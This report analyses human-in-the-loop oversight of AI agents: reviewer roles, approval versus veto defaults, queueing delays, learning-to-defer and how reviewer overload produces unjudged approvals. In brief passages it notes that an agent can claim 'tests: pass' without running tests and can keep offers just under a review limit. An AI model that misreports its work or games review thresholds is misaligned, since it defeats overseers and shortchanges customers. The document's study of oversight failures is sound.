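# Displaced and deferred responsibility in human-in-the-loop AI oversight

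## What a human reviewer is for, and how a decision can go unmade

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must review or approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. Benefits offices put a caseworker between fraud-detection software and the claimant, and insurers, software teams and AI laboratories have similar arrangements. The reviewer can approve the output, change it or refuse it. Regulators rely heavily on reviewers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the purpose of oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

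Adding a reviewer does not guarantee that anybody decides. The case may sit in a queue, a hurried reviewer may approve it without reading it, or it may be passed to a colleague who lacks the power or knowledge to settle it. Here, a decision is resolved when someone with both authority and adequate understanding has settled the case for reasons they could give.

In this invented example, an online seller of household appliances uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions, to read complaints and propose refunds. The agent pays refunds of up to €200 itself and sends larger ones to three reviewers. Each reviewer needs six minutes to judge a case properly, which includes reading the correspondence, looking at the photographs and checking the order against the warranty. One morning the agent proposes to pay €640 to a customer whose dishwasher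 leaks. The company owes her only €460. She bought two dishwashers, one for herself and one for her mother, and the agent took the price from the wrong order.

### What the reviewer supplies

Policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what they want that human to do. *Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), makes this complaint and lists nine roles a regulator might have in mind. The most obvious is catching errors, such as the mixed-up order.

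Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked and, when no reply came, began to garnish wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent in these automated cases, and 44 per cent in cases where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers added. Still, a review process is a poor safeguard if nearly half the accusations it lets through are false. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

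The reviewer should also use judgement where the general rule fits badly. Software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. This is usually reasonable, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows about the refusal can adjust the estimate. The equivalent at the refund desk might be a customer whose warranty ran out while the company's repair team kept postponing its visit.

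The reviewer is also there to answer for the result. Someone who loses money or liberty because of a decision wants reasons, partly to contest them, and a person can give reasons where software often cannot. But if the reviewer never understood the software's recommendation, their explanation is little more than a rationalisation. Crootof and colleagues hold that a reviewer may fairly bear responsibility when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An employer can fail to provide any of these without changing the reviewer's job title.

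Some of the other roles require much less. A human can serve as friction, slowing a process whose speed causes harm. For instance, a regulator could require human approval of individual trades to curb high-frequency trading. A human can also be a "stand-in", whose presence demonstrates that somebody did something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this role. The roles have different standards of success, so a person who approves everything unread has done the job of a stand-in but not that of a reviewer meant to catch errors.

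Catching errors takes more than diligence. Gaube and colleagues divide the work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, the reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention must still be feasible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on the oversight of AI agents, adds a condition that many review screens would fail: the human must be able to see into the loop without relying on the agent. If the refund screen shows only the agent's summary, with one order and one price, even a careful reviewer won't discover the other dishwasher, because they can only check the agent's account against itself.

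### Before, during or after the action

People also mean different things by "oversight" depending on when the human comes in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these positions by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process then produces no output, as when someone must approve each action. If the output takes effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or altered it, the person is a switch, as when someone monitors a system and can intervene.

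An approval requirement and a veto window can look almost identical on a diagram. An older scale of automation places a computer that acts once the human approves just one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that this one-level difference changes the kind of role the human has. If the reviewer is off sick, every case waits under an approval requirement but goes through under a veto window. The default rule, which determines whether the system allows, refuses or holds a case that no one decides in time, therefore matters a great deal. If the system pays a refund unless somebody objects within two days, the reviewer has a veto, even if the company's compliance manual calls the step an approval.

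Review afterwards, through daily logs or weekly audits, can correct the system's future behaviour but comes too late to stop the decision under review. Someone who reads Friday's list of paid refunds may be able to stop the agent from confusing orders again, but the €640 has already been paid. If the company instead holds a week's refunds until a batch review, the reviewer can still stop each one despite the delay, and Baum and Laux class this as a slower form of live monitoring. People can also exercise control before the agent starts by fixing what it may do alone, as with the €200 limit.

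Each position has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate performance works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the three and reserving case-by-case approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, which is roughly how the refund desk works. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) similarly match the position to the risk. In their clinical-trial examples, a researcher confirms the software's selection of participants, while software processes reports of non-serious side effects and hands over only those it cannot handle. They concede that review takes time,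 which an emergency ward may not have.

Baum and Laux would not call someone an overseer if they must click "approve" on every case and do so without judgement. They define an overseer as someone outside the process who is prepared and able to correct it, while a reviewer who only clicks is part of the process. This report follows common usage, which is looser, in calling both "human-in-the-loop oversight". Baum and Laux are still right that a mandatory signature shows only that a person was necessary to the outcome, not whether they exercised any control over it.

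### Duty, accountability, liability and blame

"Responsible" covers at least four relations between the reviewer and the refund, and they can come apart.

The duty to decide is forward-looking, because it concerns what whoever takes the case must do next: pay, change or refuse. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, treat such duties as attached to roles. A driver must guard against collisions because she is the driver, and a surgeon must guard against operative harm because he is the surgeon. Such a duty can exist even if nobody has done anything wrong.

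Accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but if none are possible, Bovens sees only a non-committal supply of information. Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. Even if the appliance company published every refund log, its reviewers would be accountable to no one until some body could question them about a particular refund and act on the answer.

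Legal liability concerns who must compensate or face a penalty. The company may owe the customer her money even if every employee behaved impeccably.

Blame is a judgement that someone deserves reproach, and a person can owe an explanation without deserving reproach. Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of successful explanation. A justification shows that there was no fault, for example that the refund was right on the evidence. An excuse admits a fault, such as a wrong refund amount, but shows that the reviewer is not to blame, for example because the screen hid the second order. Reviewers will often need to give an excuse rather than a justification. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without scapegoating.

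More contentiously, Baum and colleagues hold that a person who sets an AI agent's instructions remains answerable for harms within their role even when they were not at fault and could not have foreseen the particular harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a reason they had no opportunity to respond to in the situation. The reply is that the person had an earlier opportunity, when they could take precautions against harms of that type. This seems right for someone who configures an agent and can revise its instructions every week. It is harder to extend to a reviewer who inherits both the agent and the queue, and the paper covers only a single principal, not institutions or shared oversight. Its point that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's does carry over. If the provider of a faulty system is fully answerable for a harm, that does not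 make the person who used it carelessly any less answerable.

### Five ends for one refund

Suppose first that a reviewer opens the dishwasher case, spends her six minutes on it and finds the other order. She changes €640 to €460 and notes why. This is a resolved decision because somebody made it, and the customer has a person to argue with. It may still be wrong, since reasonable people make mistakes on arguable warranty claims.

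On a busier day, with more cases than the thirty an hour that three careful reviewers could manage, her colleague sees a green tick beside the order number and approves the refund in four seconds. The tick means only that the order exists. It is a proxy signal, a cheap sign of quality that a reviewer relies on instead of the case itself. The customer receives €180 too much. Had the agent picked the right order, the payment would have been correct and still nobody would have judged it. (Where no one had both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to understand it, and it took effect regardless, the result is a responsibility vacuum.)

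Or the reviewer notices something odd and forwards the case to the warehouse, where staff can see both deliveries but have no power to authorise a payment. Escalation properly means sending a case to someone with authority to decide it, so this doesn't qualify. The case is off the reviewer's list, but the duty to decide it has passed to people who cannot do so.

In a fourth version, no one opens the case, so the default rule refuses it after 72 hours and the customer gets a refusal letter. Someone at the company decided that unanswered cases should be refused, perhaps for sensible reasons, but no one judged her case. If the rule had approved late cases instead, she would have received €640, also without anyone considering her case.

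Finally, the company may set no time limit. The case then stays pending with the agent's proposal attached, and the customer still has no working dishwasher.

Only the reviewer who spent her six minutes resolved anything.

### What moves

Three terms describe what went wrong in the other versions, and each is defined by what moves.

Responsibility is deferred when someone puts off a decision they have a duty to make, so nobody answers for the case while its effects build up. A refund that waits indefinitely for a decision is a clear example.

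Responsibility displacement occurs when a duty to decide, or the blame for a decision, passes to a party that did not agree to it or cannot discharge it. The warehouse receives a duty in this way. If the company later disciplines the colleague who signed in four seconds, having given him no time to do otherwise, blame has moved too. Researchers call someone in his position a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

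Pressure displacement moves workload, urgency or risk from one stage of a process to another. The agent drafts refunds so that the company's clerks don't have to, but the reviewers then have more drafts to check. The automatic refusal clears the reviewers' queue, and the customer then has to write a complaint.

No established account appears to define deferred responsibility and pressure displacement together. The wording of both is new to this report, as is the organisational sense of responsibility displacement. That term has a well-known predecessor in the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on moral disengagement, the process by which people do harm without reproaching themselves. One mechanism of moral disengagement is displacement of responsibility, in which people believe an authority dictated their conduct and so do not feel responsible for it. A reviewer who thinks "the system recommended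 it" does something similar, treating the software as the authority.

Bandura's concept describes what happens in the mind of the person acting. The organisational definition concerns where the duty or the blame ends up, so it can apply even when nobody feels less responsible. For example, the warehouse is left with an impossible task whether the reviewer who sent it feels relieved or ashamed.

Bandura described a separate mechanism, diffusion of responsibility, in which many people share a task and each feels only slightly involved. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this when they documented the oversight of a hiring system, which had two formally designated overseers whose roles needed clearer definition. They were filling out a template, so their work identifies a hazard but does not show that it harmed any applicant. Three reviewers who share one refund queue face the same hazard,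 since each can assume that another will open the difficult case.

### When waiting is right

A reviewer can postpone a decision without failing to make it. If she can't tell which dishwasher leaks, she might ask the customer for a photograph of the serial number, put her own name on the case and set Friday as the deadline. On Friday she decides, with or without the photograph. She remains responsible throughout, and the customer can find out who has the case and when it will be decided.

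Delaying a decision is legitimate when evidence that could change the answer is coming and someone is responsible for the case until a set date. If no one is responsible for it, the same delay becomes deferred responsibility, even if the file is marked "awaiting information". There is little to wait for when no such evidence is coming, although a pause can have other uses, such as letting a second person review an irreversible payment before it is made.

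Waiting can also be right for a whole system. Baum and colleagues argue that if nobody can genuinely oversee a high-risk AI agent, its would-be operator should defer deployment until somebody can, and they count this as part of fulfilling the duty of oversight. Deferring deployment differs from leaving a case unopened because somebody has decided to wait and can say what would have to change first.

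The person affected must still be able to bear the wait. A customer with a leaking dishwasher can wait until Friday, but if the broken appliance were the fridge where she keeps her insulin, the reviewer should decide today using the information already available.

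## How review queues postpone decisions

Most of the waiting at a review desk happens because reviewers are still busy with earlier cases, not because a reviewer has chosen to wait, as when one asks for a serial number and sets a Friday deadline. The company could have predicted roughly how long the customer's case would wait from a few numbers it already has. The same is true of many other workplaces. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes customer-support chatbots, IT helpdesks and fraud-screening systems that clear routine cases and pass the rest to a limited number of people.

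### From trigger to time-out

The dishwasher refund reaches the desk because it exceeds €200. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller rule, under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. The refund meets the cost condition but might not meet the first, since an agent can be quite confident even when it has picked the wrong order.

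The agent then pauses before carrying out its proposal, notifies a person, for example by email or in a chat channel, and resumes when somebody approves. The *Guide* calls this asynchronous approval and recommends it for long-running tasks. The agent can send the notification instantly, but that does not mean anyone has taken the case.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for building legal and company rules into the software that runs an agent. In its worked example, an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while the procurement managers rule on it. If a manager approves the order, it goes out. If a manager refuses it, the agent makes a new plan. If a manager changes it, the software repeats all its checks on the new version before sending it. At the refund desk, a rule against refunding more than the purchase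 price would then catch the mistake if a reviewer typed €4,600 instead of €460.

If ten minutes pass without a ruling, the system refuses the order and ends the agent's run. A time-out is therefore harsher than a refusal, because after a refusal the agent can still propose something else.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that permission software that can only allow or deny actions is too crude for agents. It adds six other responses, including escalating to a human and deferring until some condition holds, such as the arrival of a photograph. Both can appear on a screen as "pending", although an escalated refund may be waiting only because nobody has reviewed it.

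### How long a case waits

Besanson estimates the wait with a standard model that queueing theorists call M/M/c. It needs three quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the average number of cases that arrive per hour, from all the agents that share the desk.
- c is the number of reviewers.
- μ (mu) is the number of cases each reviewer can judge per hour.

The whole desk can judge cμ cases an hour. Dividing arrivals by this figure gives the utilisation, ρ = λ/(cμ), which is the share of the desk's capacity that the arrivals use up. As long as ρ is below 1, the mean wait before a reviewer opens a case is

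W = P / (cμ − λ)

where P, the Erlang-C probability, is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. The denominator is the spare capacity in cases per hour, so waits become long when spare capacity becomes small.

P depends on the same three quantities. For a desk with three reviewers, P = x / (1 + a + a²/2 + x), where a = λ/μ is the average number of reviewers at work and x = a³ / (6(1 − ρ)).

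At the refund desk c is 3 and, at six minutes a review, μ is 10. If 24 cases arrive an hour, a is 2.4, ρ is 0.8 and P comes to about 0.65. Dividing by the spare capacity of six cases an hour gives 0.108 hours, or about 6.5 minutes. The same calculation for busier days gives the following:

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
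| 24 | 80% | 65% | 6.5 minutes | 3% |
| 27 | 90% | 82% | 16 minutes | 18% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 91% | 36 minutes | 43% |
| 33 | 110% | eventually all | grows without limit | eventually all |

When cases rise by 19 per cent, from 24 to 28.5, the mean wait becomes more than five times as long. The reviewers still have 5 per cent of their time free, so a manager looking at the staffing figures could easily conclude that the desk is coping.

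The formula no longer applies at 33 cases an hour, because three more cases arrive every hour than the reviewers can judge. After twenty working days of eight hours, the backlog is 480 cases, or 16 hours' work for the whole desk, so a new case waits two working days. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates a team of developers and coding agents, calculates its backlog the same way. The backlog at the end of each sprint (a fixed period of work, often two weeks) is the escalations left over from the previous sprint, plus the new ones, minus those that people resolved. The simulated agents also escalate more often as flaws accumulate in the code, so neglected maintenance adds to the queue.

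Whoever sets the escalation rule also sets λ, the rate at which cases arrive for review. If the company lowers the agent's limit from €200 to €150 and arrivals rise from 24 to 28.5 as a result, supervision looks stricter but customers wait five times longer. Besanson concludes that a company cannot choose the escalation rule and the staffing separately. With a fourth reviewer, the mean wait at 28.5 cases would fall from 36 minutes to under two and a half.

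These figures assume that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. They also assume that the reviewers are interchangeable, are always at their desks, and take the oldest case first from one shared line, and that no case leaves until someone decides it. A real refund desk would violate most of these assumptions. One faulty batch of dishwashers, or a bad update to the agent, could produce forty complaints in one morning, and bunched arrivals make the wait longer than the formula predicts. On the other hand, if every review took exactly six minutes, the wait would be roughly half as long.

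That last point matters a lot when AI does part of the work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a related model in which review times can follow any distribution. The mean wait is the product of three factors: congestion, ρ/(1 − ρ); variability, (1 + v²)/2, where v is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean; and the mean review time. An AI draft usually lowers the mean review time, but it can also raise the variability, because some of the draft's errors get past the reviewer and come back later as long repairs.

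Suppose a single reviewer receives eight cases an hour and handles each by hand in exactly six minutes. With AI drafts she needs only three minutes per case, but one case in twenty comes back and takes her another forty. Her average work per case falls from six minutes to five, but the mean wait rises from 12 minutes to 20. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. It does not always occur, because when a reviewer working by hand is close to overload, even a modest saving in average time can shorten the queue despite the occasional long repair. They derived this result and did not test it in an actual office, but it requires only that drafts save time on average and sometimes need long repairs.

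Good data on waiting times are hard to find, partly because studies of generative AI at work usually report tasks completed per hour or average handling time. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a review that puts the productivity gains in field experiments at 15 to 30 per cent. Even if accurate, such a figure doesn't measure how long a case waited before anyone opened it. To measure that delay and its effects, a company has to record when each case arrives, when a reviewer opens it and when the ruling takes effect, and count the cases that lapse.

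### When the answer comes too late

If utilisation is below 1, the reviewers eventually get to every case. Besanson also requires them to do so within the reversibility window, the time during which an action can still be stopped or undone. If the wait is longer than that, escalation fails however careful the reviewers are. He calls escalation without any time bound "deferred autonomy".

Suppose the company gives reviewers at the refund desk a veto instead of an approval step. The agent sends each refund to the bank at once, and the company can recall it within thirty minutes. At 24 cases an hour, the average refund reaches a reviewer after 6.5 minutes, which leaves ample time for a six-minute review. At 28.5 cases an hour, the mean wait is 36 minutes, and 43 per cent of refunds pass the recall limit before anyone opens them. This happens even though the queue is stable and the reviewers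 work carefully. A reviewer may discover the second dishwasher in the €640 case and record the right amount when she can no longer stop the payment.

Comparing the mean wait with the window is a generous test, though, because many cases can miss the window even when the mean wait is inside it. In the same model, the share of cases that wait longer than a time t is P multiplied by e raised to the power −(cμ − λ)t. With a ten-minute limit like the one for purchase orders, at 24 cases an hour, the mean wait is 6.5 minutes, but about 24 per cent of cases wait longer than ten minutes. (The true share would be somewhat lower if late cases dropped out, since the others would move up.) The review itself also has to fit inside the window. The share of cases that miss the window is therefore a better measure than the mean wait.

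For a desk that is too slow, Besanson suggests adding reviewers, escalating earlier, forbidding the action outright, or refusing any case that nobody answers in time. Escalating earlier works only if it gives reviewers more time for the same cases. If the earlier trigger also catches more cases, it raises the arrival rate λ and lengthens the wait.

He also suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules when it plans, so that it attempts fewer things that need a ruling. He thinks that under heavy load, halving the escalations may help more than hiring reviewers. The figures for the refund desk support this. At 33 cases an hour, a fourth reviewer would bring the mean wait to about 5.5 minutes, while halving the arrivals would bring it to 1.3 minutes with the existing three. But escalations can also fall because the agent makes wrong decisions that stay within its limits. An agent that plans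 around a €200 limit might offer €199 to a customer who is owed €460, and no reviewer would see her case.

### What happens to an unanswered case

The default rule decides what becomes of cases that nobody reaches, and so it decides who pays for the shortage of reviewers.

The overloaded desk receives 33 cases an hour, and a rule refuses any case after 72 hours. The backlog grows by 24 cases a day. Ignoring weekends, it reaches 720 cases after thirty working days, or three full days of work, and new cases hit the time limit just as the reviewers get to them. From then on, the reviewers decide 30 cases an hour and the rule refuses the other three, so the queue stops growing. This would look like recovery on a manager's chart, but one customer in eleven now receives a refusal letter about a case that no one has read, and the others wait almost three days for a six-minute decision. Some of the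 refused customers will complain, which brings them back as new cases.

If the rule approved late cases by default instead, the backlog would level off at the same size and the company would pay three unreviewed refunds an hour. The company would bear the cost when the agent proposed too much, as with the €180 overpayment, but customers offered too little would lose out. If late cases stayed pending, the backlog would keep growing and every customer would wait longer, including those with obvious claims.

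Besanson insists that an action be refused when no reviewer is available. If it goes ahead anyway, he argues, escalation does nothing under load, which is when the company most needs it. Tallam's architecture follows the same principle, allowing an action to proceed only if every control that applies to it has positively taken effect.

Denying a request by default when no reviewer responds seems right for a €50,000 purchase order, because the company that wanted the goods bears the delay and can hire another procurement manager. It is less clearly right for a refund, where the refusal affects a customer who has no say in the staffing. Denial also isn't always the cautious choice. If fraud-screening software proposes to freeze a suspicious transfer and no analyst responds, denying the proposal lets the money go through. A default rule therefore has to specify what happens to the transfer,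 since "deny" only describes what happens to the request.

### Teaching a model when to ask

A fixed limit of €200 is a blunt way to choose cases for review, because it sends reviewers straightforward €250 refunds and lets doubtful €180 ones through. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to choose which cases go to reviewers, an approach called "learning to defer".

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a classifier answers cases and a gate decides, for each case, whether to use the classifier's answer or a person's. Training minimises total errors, counting the classifier's on the cases it keeps and the person's on the cases handed over, so the gate learns to compare how well the classifier and the person would do on a case. The classifier's uncertainty is not a sufficient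 reason to defer, because handing over a case does not reduce errors if the person would do no better.

The usual way of modelling human review leaves out the queue. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) criticise earlier work for assigning a fixed penalty to each human answer, as though a company could get as many answers as it liked. A fraud unit or a hospital department has a fixed team, and each case sent to it delays every case behind it. The real penalty for asking a human therefore rises and falls with the backlog.

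Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, model limited capacity but not waiting time. They give each person or model a fixed long-run share of the cases, for example 10 per cent for a human expert and 90 per cent for software. The best rule takes each candidate's expected accuracy, subtracts a "shadow price" for using up that candidate's capacity, and picks the highest result. If the expert is better than the software at everything, she should get the tenth of cases where her advantage is largest. This is a sensible way to ration an expert, but it leaves the software to decide many cases on which she would have done better.

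The closest match to the refund desk is *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026). A language model answers questions and can pass any of them to an expert, who is always right but has a queue that holds at most eight. In the main experiments, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a review carries a penalty of 0.25. If the expert could answer immediately, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75 per cent. As the queue fills, this threshold drops, because each new case adds to the delay. Wang and Rachev similarly prove that, in their own model, the level of risk that justifies escalation rises with the backlog.

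The same doubtful case would go to a human reviewer on a quiet afternoon but not on a busy one. This is the correct policy given the costs. It is also a pure case of pressure displacement, because the queue stays manageable only if the people whose cases no longer qualify for review bear a higher risk of error, and they will not normally know that they applied at a busy time.

Deferral rules that ignore the queue do worse still. Saketos and colleagues simulated 50,000 medical exam questions with an expert who finished a case in one round out of five on average. Rules that ignored the backlog kept the queue full in 41 to 56 per cent of rounds. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer anything and the model's answer stands however doubtful it is, so these rules defaulted to "allow" about half the time. They fell short of the best possible policy by more than 200 times as much as the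 best rule that took the queue into account.

The system gets feedback on the model's answers only when an expert checks them. A few lucky answers early on can make the model look reliable on some type of question. The system then stops sending that type to experts, so it gets no feedback that could correct the impression. Saketos and colleagues tested a simple learner with this weakness a hundred times on one set of maths problems, and its extra loss ranged from 11 to 10,658. Their own algorithm avoids this problem by assuming the worst about any confidence level that experts have not yet checked often enough, which uses some review capacity for learning.

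The model's confidence may not be much of a guide either. In one study, confidence was measured by generating twenty answers to each question and counting how many agreed. Even when all twenty answers to a medical question agreed, the stronger of two models was right only 79 per cent of the time.

Wang and Rachev also consider the case where the software gets worse, as the refund agent might after a change in warranty terms. The best policy is then to escalate more cases and let the queue grow for a while, but the number of reviewers stays the same. They show that if cases arrive fast enough and the software is unreliable enough, no policy can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue finite. This limit is theoretical and would be hard to locate exactly in a real office, but it is worrying because the failures that make review most necessary also overwhelm the reviewers.

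### Short queues and good decisions

The simulations suggest some caution about aiming for a short queue or judging managers by it. In another experiment, on artificial data, Saketos and colleagues slowed the expert from one case every round to one every five rounds. The average queue stayed below one case throughout, but the system kept it short by deferring less, and accuracy fell from 99.4 to 77.1 per cent. The model on its own got 67.8 per cent right. They also raised the penalty for each waiting case a hundredfold. The mean queue shrank from 2.84 cases to 0.23, but the share of questions that went to the expert fell from 50 to 23 per cent, and accuracy dropped from 91 to 81 per cent.

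The experts in these simulations never make mistakes or get tired. Zhang and colleagues instead simulate an expert who improves during a short warm-up and then deteriorates as cases accumulate. Their system takes the day's workload into account, so it may avoid giving a hard case to an exhausted person. It was more accurate than methods that assume constant performance, but its fatigue curves are based on the psychological literature, not on observations of reviewers at work. As a real example, the researchers cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical day's load was 50. One case cannot show how fast judgement declines, but it shows that a person can keep clearing cases long after somebody should have stopped sending them.

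The biggest weakness of the M/M/c model as a description of human review is that it holds the service rate μ constant at ten cases an hour however long the queue gets, while real reviewers can speed up. Bartolucci and Vivo show that under congestion it is rational for reviewers to check fewer AI outputs and spend less time on each one they check, because every minute on one case delays all the others.

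If the three reviewers at the desk with 33 arrivals an hour cut their time per case from six minutes to four, they can clear 45 cases an hour. No backlog forms, almost nobody is refused under the 72-hour rule, and the mean wait is 2.7 minutes, less than half the wait with 24 arrivals an hour and full reviews. Every measure of waiting improves, but a proper review still takes six minutes, and a reviewer who stops after four may not have reached the second dishwasher.

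## How overloaded reviewers approve without judging

Suppose the company now lets the agent handle complaints about all its brands, and 72 cases an hour reach the refund desk. The three reviewers have 180 working minutes between them each hour, so they can spend only 2.5 minutes on a case instead of the six that a proper review takes. Reviewing every case properly would take eight reviewers. If the company doesn't hire more, either the cases pile up or the reviewers approve refunds they haven't judged.

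Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that once the volume is high enough, approving without reading becomes the normal result of a system working as designed, rather than a lapse by individual reviewers. They write about software teams in which AI agents propose code changes and a developer must approve each one, but they extend the claim to any work that combines fast automated decisions with individual human sign-off.

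### Authority without capacity

The argument compares the rate at which a system generates decisions needing approval (G) with the rate at which people can meaningfully verify them (H). For the refund desk as a whole, G is 72 an hour and H is 30.

Romanchuk and Bondar then separate authority from capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if they hold the formal right to trigger it and the organisation recognises them as the person who decided, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what went into the decision, how the result came about and how it could go wrong well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity requires expertise, but also time, attention and access to the primary material, which at the refund desk means the emails, the photographs and the order history.

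The formal definition of a responsibility vacuum for a decision D is:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, D took effect, and no person or body E had both authority over D and capacity for it.

The reviewer of the €640 dishwasher refund has the authority to pay it but, with 2.5 minutes, lacks the capacity to understand it. The warehouse staff could find both deliveries but cannot authorise a payment. The reviewers' manager has the authority but even less time. If the refund goes out, there is a responsibility vacuum, because nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to judge it. If a reviewer approves the same refund in four seconds on a quiet morning, there is no vacuum, because she could have judged it. The customer receives €180 too much in both cases, but the company can fairly ask the reviewer to explain her approval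 only in the second.

Reviewers can understand every decision as long as the rate at which agents produce decisions (G) does not exceed the reviewers' capacity (H). Once G passes H, reviewers have less time for each decision, and when G exceeds τH, they have less than the minimum they need to understand it. The threshold τ (tau) differs between workplaces. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that review then abruptly stops testing the decision and becomes what they call ritual review, in which reviewers still sign off without understanding what they approve. Better tools and training can raise τ, but a company can always run more agents in parallel, while each extra reviewer adds at most one more reviewer's capacity.

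The refund desk is at 2.4 times H. Nobody can say whether that is past τ, because Romanchuk and Bondar took no measurements. Their code examples are schematic, and they hold that the argument only needs τ to exist, not to have a known value. This is fair for part of the argument. Reviewers who have two and a half minutes for six minutes' work can't judge every case properly, and showing this doesn't require a survey.

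The claim that the change is sudden needs empirical evidence, because the arithmetic doesn't imply it. A reviewer who has five minutes for a case that needs six would probably still catch most mistakes, and with 2.5 minutes she might catch the ones that show up in the emails. Reviewers could also divide their time unevenly. At 72 cases an hour, the desk could give 30 the full six minutes and approve the other 42 without judging them. At 40 cases an hour, the same approach would leave only ten unjudged. The share of cases that someone judges would then fall gradually as volume rises, and a desk that chose its 30 cases well would probably catch more mistakes than one that gave every case 2.5 minutes.

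The definition also has a gap when reviewing is uneven. The reviewers could have judged any one of the 42 cases, but not all of them. Romanchuk and Bondar don't say whether a reviewer has capacity for a case if judging it would mean neglecting another.

The derivation also assumes that a person must sign each decision, that nobody owns decisions in batches, and that the organisation favours throughput over depth of review. Without the last assumption, a company could let cases wait, and it would get a backlog instead of a vacuum. Romanchuk and Bondar have therefore shown that a company will get approvals that nobody has judged if it won't slow its agents, hire reviewers, let cases wait or change who owns the decisions. This is a narrower result than their word "structural" suggests, but a manager could easily rule out all four options without noticing.

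The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or damaging to get wrong, such as merging code, releasing software and making payments. This boundary is unclear because a reversible decision is final in practice if nobody looks at it again. Developers can undo a merge and the refund company may be able to recall a payment, but the person best placed to notice the mistake in time is the reviewer who had no time to read the case.

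### Whether more automated checks help

Companies often respond to a bad approval by adding an automated check. Romanchuk and Bondar think this speeds up the shift to ritual review. Many software teams use continuous integration, a set of automated tests that run on each proposed change before a person approves it. Every new test gives the reviewer another green mark to look at but no extra time. Marks are much faster to read than code, so a hurried reviewer shifts her attention to them. Eventually the whole team expects this. Anyone can still open the code, but reading it is no longer part of the routine. Reviewers work the same hours but become less able to understand changes, which the model represents as a lower H.

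The marks also show less than a hurried reviewer may assume. A passing test shows only that the code met that test's requirements. The tests may miss likely failures, and the change may not be what anyone wanted. Some marks are nearly worthless, such as one that a program adds when it finds the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report, because the agent can write those words without running the tests.

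At the refund desk, the company might respond to the dishwasher mistake by adding ticks for a matching customer name, a valid warranty and an attached photograph. The reviewer would then see four green ticks instead of one on the €640 refund, because the wrong order belongs to the same customer and is also for a dishwasher under warranty.

But a check can also reduce the number of cases that reach a reviewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones automatically, and sends only the remainder to a person. Huang and Zhou intend this as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people who face too many prompts click "approve" reflexively. If such rules settled 48 of the 72 refunds an hour, the reviewers would have 7.5 minutes for each of the other 24.

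This may not fully solve the problem, because six minutes is only an average and software will mostly settle the easy cases. Suppose the 48 easy refunds would have taken four minutes each and the 24 hard ones take ten, which still averages six. The reviewers now have 7.5 minutes for each ten-minute case. That is better than 2.5 minutes for a six-minute case, but the desk is still overloaded even though the software has taken over two thirds of the refunds. Nobody judges those 48 refunds, so the company also has to be right about which ones are low-risk.

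Another kind of check makes a proper review quicker. If the screen listed all of a customer's orders side by side, a reviewer could spot the second dishwasher in seconds, and H would rise. Automation can therefore raise or lower H, depending on whether it helps the reviewer look at the case or gives her a reason not to. Romanchuk and Bondar rely on earlier research into people's trust in automated cues and do not show any team reading less after it added tests.

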